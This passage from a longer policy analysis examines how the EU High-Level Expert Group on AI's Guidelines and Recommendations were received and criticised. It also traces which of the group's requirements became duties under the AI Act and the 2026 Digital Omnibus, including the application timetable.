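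In the chapter on regulation, the group wanted the rules to depend on risk. A program that recommends songs needs less control than one that affects people's health or livelihood. For systems that could have a significant impact on human lives, Smuha reports, the group asked policy-makers to consider three obligations:

- Traceability, meaning records from which someone can reconstruct how the system reached a decision.
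- Auditability, so that an outsider can inspect the system.
- Oversight before the system goes into use. For software that ranks job applicants, this would mean a check before it ranked anyone.

Smuha describes this as translating the requirements of the Guidelines into binding regulation. Her description is fair, though the group asked the Commission to "consider" and "explore" such rules, which left the Commission free to decide against them. The group was firmer in rejecting legal personality for AI systems and robots. Molavi Vasse'i, who is mostly critical of the Guidelines, praises this recommendation because legal personality would let people shift their liability onto a machine.

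Smuha's paper focuses less on the investment side, which is a large part of the group's document. The group wanted a single European market for trustworthy AI and a new public-private partnership to support AI in particular industries. It also proposed 720 professorships in AI ethics, one for every major European university. Metzinger and another member, Mark Coeckelbergh, complained in April 2020 that the Commission had ignored the proposal for professorships. In *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background, they concluded that the few ethicists in the group had been "nothing but a fig leaf".

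The Recommendations refute the claim that the group as a whole wanted to keep AI free of law. They are weaker evidence against the claim that talking about ethics delays law. Klöver and Fanta report that the group broke off its discussion of legislation in November 2018 because it feared that the Guidelines would not be ready in time. Work on ethics therefore delayed work on law by some months, and DigitalEurope, which saw little need for stricter laws, had no reason to mind. A tight timetable is enough to explain the delay, although a deliberate delay would have had the same effect.

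How others presented the group's work also differed from what the group wanted. On the day the Recommendations came out, the first assembly of the European AI Alliance held a panel on regulation titled "50 shades of self-regulation". According to Molavi Vasse'i, most of the panellists were critical of self-regulation, but the moderator, who was also a member of the expert group, left this out of his public summary. Smuha's argument shows that the experts did not offer the Guidelines as a substitute for law, but it doesn't rule out others using them that way.

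In *A Critical Take on the Policy Recommendations* (2020), Veale, a researcher in law and technology at University College London, found significant deficits in how the group framed the problems and in whose expertise it drew on. He also criticised the group for not acknowledging the power and infrastructure on which modern information economies depend.

The objection about infrastructure is easy to miss when AI is treated as a series of separate products. An auditor could approve every hiring program on the market without asking who owns the data centres they run on, or what the owner can demand from the companies that depend on them. Molavi Vasse'i similarly complains that governments that store sensitive data with Amazon or use its image recognition benefit from the technology they should be policing. Molavi Vasse'i's proposed remedy is public digital infrastructure, and a new partnership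 with the same companies would be a step in the wrong direction.

None of this contradicts Smuha's four premises, since someone can accept that the group asked for binding rules and still think it asked for the wrong ones.

### International reach and piloting

Smuha also defends the Guidelines by pointing to their influence abroad. In May 2019 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published its own principles for AI, which 42 countries adopted. According to Smuha, the OECD principles largely match the Guidelines and use the same term, "trustworthy AI". In June the G20, whose members include China and Russia, expressed support for principles drawn from the OECD's. Smuha thinks this spread confirms that the expert group's framework is sound.

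The OECD's agreement with the group is weak confirmation because, as Smuha herself mentions, several of the group's experts also sat on the OECD's expert group, as did the Commission. To some extent, the same people were agreeing with themselves. Molavi Vasse'i draws the opposite lesson to Smuha's from the Beijing AI Principles, which contain much the same list although they come from a state that practises mass surveillance and censorship. If such a state can sign up to the same words, the words do not settle much, and everything depends on how each government interprets them.

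Smuha would probably accept some of this, since she calls the OECD principles relatively abstract and says it remains to be seen how countries will implement them. She argues that the Guidelines go further because they include an assessment list and require auditability for systems above a certain level of risk. Meanwhile, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, was looking beyond voluntary principles. Ó Fathaigh (2019) reports in *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* that the Council's foreign ministers agreed on 17 May 2019 to examine whether a legal framework for AI was feasible.

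The paper's most original idea is to compare the pilot of the assessment list, which was still running when Smuha wrote, to "policy sandboxing", in which regulators test an approach on a limited scale before they commit to it. Organisations would try out the questions, and the Commission would learn which safeguards work in which sectors before regulating. Smuha calls this "regulatory humility" and thinks it could make Europe the "smartest" regulator, but she warns that the Commission might not use what it learned.

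The Commission could learn from the pilot whether the questions were clear and whether companies could answer them. It could learn much less about how companies behave when a rule costs them money, because the pilot was voluntary. A company that wanted to delay regulation would also recommend learning first, and an outsider can hardly tell that motive from a sincere wish to learn unless the learning has an end date.

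Smuha answers the critics by citing von der Leyen's promise to legislate within 100 days. But the promise is hard to reconcile with Smuha's case for patience, since a regulator in that much of a hurry cannot wait for results. The Commission published a policy paper on AI regulation on 19 February 2020, five months before the group presented its final assessment list. Metzinger and Coeckelbergh complained in Tagesspiegel Background that the Commission had not waited for the group's results and had left the members to read about the paper in the press.

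## How the group's work entered the AI Act

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's binding law on AI. Lawmakers signed it in June 2024, five years after the expert group published its Guidelines. The Act mentions the group by name, lists its seven key requirements, and includes a ban on social scoring like the one the group had proposed. But the list of requirements is not binding, and much of the law's structure comes from elsewhere.

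### From endorsement to law

The European Commission responded to the Guidelines on the day they came out. In a policy paper, *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), it called the group's work "valuable input for its policy-making" and supported all seven requirements. It encouraged companies to try the Guidelines but stressed that they created no new legal obligations, and it promised to review the results of the pilot before proposing "any next steps".

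The paper did anticipate the later law in one respect. The Commission wanted supervision of AI to depend on its impact, because suggesting an unsuitable book is much less dangerous than misdiagnosing a cancer. The group also argued for risk-based rules in its Recommendations two months later.

Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*, published in March 2025, gives the fullest explanation of why the Commission then decided to legislate. She writes that the Commission did not envisage new regulation in 2018, when the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, had only just begun to apply. She attributes the change to the legal gaps that the expert group pointed out, pressure from civil society for mandatory rules, and some companies' wish for legal certainty. Her account is the most direct statement that the group helped bring about the law. She was the group's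 Coordinator, but she gives it only part of the credit.

Von der Leyen's 2019 pledge is harder to trace to the group. When Smuha reported it that August, she connected it to the previous Commission's focus on AI, not to anything the experts had written. Within the 100 days von der Leyen had pledged, the Commission produced a White Paper, which Smuha describes as a blueprint for a possible regulation. The Commission published its proposal for the regulation in April 2021, more than a year after the 100 days ended.

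On its page about the group, the European Commission lists the White Paper among the initiatives that used the group's recommendations, and says that the seven requirements "are guiding the upcoming legislative steps in AI". The Commission has some reason to give its own advisers generous credit, and the page does not identify any rule that came from them.

The proposal then went to the Council, which represents national governments, and to the European Parliament. According to European Sources Online, the Council settled its position in December 2022 and Parliament in June 2023. They reached a compromise in December 2023, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

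Lawmakers credited the group in the Act's recitals, the numbered paragraphs before the articles. Recitals give the reasons for a law and help courts interpret it, but they create no duties. Under *Recital 7* (European Commission), the rules for high-risk systems "should also take into account" the Guidelines and a political declaration on digital rights. *Recital 27* (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) lists the seven requirements as "seven non-binding ethical principles".

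That description is slightly wrong, since the group had four principles and derived the seven requirements from them. The recital also lists accountability without describing it, as it does the other six. Lawmakers seem to have summarised the Guidelines rather than turned them into law line by line. They wanted the seven to be a basis for voluntary codes of conduct and, "when possible", to influence the design of AI models.

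### Which requirements became duties

The AI Act's binding rules are in its articles, and most of the relevant ones apply only to high-risk AI systems. The table matches these rules to the group's requirements by subject.

| Key requirement | Closest rules in the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Design that allows human oversight (Article 14); for some users, an assessment of the impact on fundamental rights (Article 27) |
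| Technical robustness and safety | Risk management (Article 9); accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) |
| Privacy and data governance | Quality and governance of data (Article 10); privacy itself remains mainly a matter for the GDPR |
| Transparency | Documentation, automatic logs and information for users (Articles 11 to 13); disclosure of chatbots and synthetic content (Article 50) |
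| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Detection and correction of bias (Article 10) |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Mostly voluntary codes (Article 95) |
| Accountability | Documentation and logs; registration in an EU database (Article 71); supervision and fines (Articles 70 and 99) |

The Act matches the Guidelines well on robustness, data and transparency, but poorly on society and the environment. It adds most to the Guidelines in the last row. National authorities can investigate, anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to them, and the largest fines reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For high-risk systems, someone will now have to check a company's claims, which nobody had to do under the Guidelines.

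The group intended its requirements to apply to all AI systems, but the Act imposes no new duties on systems outside its regulated categories. Providers of these systems can voluntarily adopt the high-risk rules through a code of conduct. Under Article 95, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, such codes can also cover the EU's ethical guidelines and environmental sustainability. The Guidelines therefore remain voluntary for most software, as they were in 2019.

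The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, gives CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk use. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the software. It will have to manage the risks, examine its data for bias, document the system, build in logs, give the employer information about the system and make sure the system is accurate. Many of the questions in ALTAI, the group's final assessment list, will no longer be optional for the provider.

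The employer is a "deployer" and has a separate set of duties under Article 26. The group wanted every organisation to begin by assessing the effect on fundamental rights. Article 27 requires this only of public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers of certain systems for credit and insurance. A public hospital that uses software to rank applicants for nursing jobs will need an assessment, but an ordinary private employer using the same software will not. Recital 96 connects the duty to tasks in the public interest, such as education and healthcare. That distinction is reasonable for services, but an applicant whom the software wrongly rejects is harmed just as much when the employer is private.

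The human oversight requirement is also weaker than it may sound. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. In the example, a program that lets the recruiter open and reverse any of the 3,800 rejections could satisfy the design rule even if the recruiter rarely does so.

The law is now more specific than the group was about the conflict between correcting bias and protecting privacy. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act and moved the rules on this into a new Article 4a. A provider may use sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnicity, to look for bias only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. To do so, it must protect the data, keep it from other parties,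 and delete it once it has corrected the bias. It must also record why it needed the data, and the group had recommended documenting this kind of trade-off. Deployers may process such data under the same conditions, but are not obliged to.

The high-risk duties don't cover some of the group's questions. Neither the provider nor the employer has to ask whether recruiters are losing their skills, or what happens to an applicant when every large employer in a city buys the same program.

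### Scoring, surveillance and weapons

Article 5 bans certain uses of AI. Metzinger and Bergmann had drafted rules of this kind for the Guidelines, but the group replaced them with "critical concerns".

The Act's ban on social scoring covers private companies as well as governments, whereas the sentence the group had dropped from its draft concerned only governments. But the ban is narrower than it first appears, because lawmakers explain in the text of the Act that accompanies Smuha's note that they object to scores that lead to bad treatment in an unrelated part of life, or to treatment out of proportion to what the person did. Lawful evaluation for a specific purpose, which would normally include ranking applicants by their qualifications, is still allowed. However, the program in the example also reads applicants' social media, and an employer who rejects people because of unrelated private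 behaviour comes closer to the ban.

The group had asked for limits on surveillance, and lawmakers wrote a narrow prohibition. Police may not use AI to identify people in public places in real time, for instance by matching faces on a live camera to a database. The exceptions are finding certain victims, preventing a terrorist attack or a threat to life, and locating suspects in listed offences that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. A court or an independent authority must authorise each use, normally in advance.

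This ban does not cover a shopping centre that scans customers' faces, because the scanning is not for law enforcement. However, remote biometric identification is on the high-risk list, so providers of such systems will have duties. A separate ban prevents companies from building face databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet or security cameras. The Guidelines had left companies to decide whether to sell such products, and the Act settles at least part of that question.

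The group used predictive policing as its example of difficult trade-offs. Article 5 of the AI Act restricts predictions that a particular person will commit a crime. This restriction does not cover a police force that only forecasts which neighbourhoods will have burglaries.

The group had supported a binding position on autonomous weapons, but the AI Act does not provide one. Lawmakers excluded systems used solely for military, defence or national security purposes. They reasoned that international law was a better framework for the use of lethal force and that national security is the responsibility of the member states.

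### The models that the group did not foresee

General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can perform many tasks, and companies build them into many products. Neither the group's requirements and assessment list nor the Commission's proposal of April 2021 contained separate rules for these models. The Council and Parliament added a chapter on them during the negotiations. Smuha attributes the change to the rapid spread of generative AI, especially after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

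Providers of these models must keep technical documentation, comply with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content they used for training. A model poses "systemic risk" if it is among the most capable and could have serious effects across many products and much of society. Its provider must also test it, including by deliberately trying to make it fail, and must reduce the risks, report serious incidents and ensure cybersecurity.

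The group's method is difficult to apply to a language model because the assessment list starts from a particular system and the people it affects. A team building software for recruiters knows that job applicants are at risk, but the developer of a language model cannot know whether customers will use it to write advertisements, screen patients or both.

The experts had come closest to this subject when they disagreed over whether AGI counted as a long-term risk at all. The members who wanted society to prepare for severe and uncertain risks look somewhat better in hindsight than those who wanted the topic removed. Even so, the Act's definition of systemic risk refers to a model's reach and to negative effects that are actual or "reasonably foreseeable", while the "black swans" in the Guidelines were by definition not foreseeable.

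### How much of the law came from the group

The recitals explicitly credit the group, but a lawmaker can cite a document for support after deciding what to do. Resemblance between the texts is weaker evidence of influence. Human oversight, for example, is one of the group's requirements and the subject of Article 14, but according to IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the OECD had also recognised it as a critical element in its 2019 AI principles. Since several people sat on both the EU and OECD expert groups, it may be impossible to separate the two influences.

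The definition of AI is a clearer case of outside influence. Article 3 of the Act closely follows the OECD's definition, although the expert group had published its own alongside the Guidelines.

Product-safety law was probably the largest other influence on the Act's design. The EU had long regulated toys, cars and medical devices by setting requirements that a product must meet before anyone can sell it. Smuha calls the AI Act "product safety legislation at heart" because it treats AI systems the same way. Standards bodies write technical standards, and the law presumes that systems following them comply. The group's call for oversight before a system goes into use fits this model well, but the model did not depend on the group.

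Lawmakers also had an economic reason to legislate, which would have existed even without any ethics guidelines. Some member states were considering their own AI laws, and 27 sets of rules would have made it harder to sell software across the EU. The Act prevents this by stopping countries from adding restrictions that it does not authorise.

The group's influence is easiest to see in the Act's vocabulary. Article 1, in the text held by ETO AGORA, a collection of AI laws and policies, makes the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI one of the Act's purposes. The Recommendations are a more plausible influence on the decision to legislate than the Guidelines are. According to a 2019 Inside Privacy article, the Guidelines did not appear to support specific further regulation. Two months later, in the Recommendations, the group asked the Commission to consider binding rules on traceability,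 auditability and prior oversight, and all three now have counterparts in the rules for high-risk systems. That sequence, together with Smuha's account, makes some causal influence likely, but it does not show that the Commission would have acted differently without the group.

### Smuha's verdict and the main objections

Smuha did not treat the law as a simple success for the group. She and several colleagues answered the 2021 proposal in *How the EU Can Achieve Legally Trustworthy AI*. The title implies that the proposal did not yet achieve this, and it addresses the "lawful" condition that the Guidelines had left unexplained. She and Karen Yeung later wrote a chapter on the final Act, subtitled *Beyond Motherhood and Apple Pie* after an idiom for values that nobody opposes.

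Her 2025 note is more restrained. She reports that some people find the Act's burdens too heavy and others find it "woefully insufficient", and thinks both groups have valid concerns. She also points out that many of the prohibitions have detailed qualifications and exceptions.

Fundamental rights are hard to test, which is one difficulty with treating AI as a product. An engineer can measure whether a car stops within a given distance, but a technical standard for hiring software would have to specify how large a difference between men's and women's scores is acceptable, which is partly a political question. A defender of the Act can reply that the alternative in 2019 was to let each company answer that question alone, and that the Act at least requires the provider to look for bias and document what it did.

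*Assessing high-risk artificial intelligence*, a study by the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency based on interviews with developers, sellers and users, calls the Act a milestone but warns that its broad definitions could create loopholes. Lawmakers can respond by updating the list of high-risk uses, and they have already added to the list of bans, but it is unclear whether they will act quickly enough.

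Raposo (2026) makes the opposite complaint in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, arguing that the Act overregulates and asks too much of high-risk systems. On this view, the Omnibus made mostly cosmetic changes and only gave the EU more time. The European Commission maintains that most AI systems pose little or no risk and that earlier laws were insufficient for the rest. This is a fair answer to the charge that the Act burdens all software, but it is less help to a small company whose only product is on the high-risk list.

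### What applies in December 2026

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. Providers were supposed to have technical standards to follow by then, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Only one of the standards, on quality management, had come out by October 2026. Many national authorities were not ready either.

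Parliament approved the Omnibus on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, as the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) records. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. The timetable is now as follows:

| Date | Rules that start to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans; a duty to promote AI literacy among staff |
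| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including most disclosure duties in Article 50 |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on AI that produces intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material; marking of synthetic content by systems already on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring, education and credit scoring |
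| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices |

As of December 2026, the bans, the disclosure duties and the rules for general-purpose models are in force. The postponement did not cover the duties on chatbots and deepfakes, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The duties closest to the group's seven requirements do not yet apply.

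The rules for high-risk systems will not apply to every system as soon as they take effect. Under the Omnibus, a high-risk system already on the market before its deadline is exempt until the provider significantly changes the design, and the provider can keep selling the same model to new customers. A private employer could therefore buy an old ranking program in 2028 that nobody has had to check against the new rules. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030.
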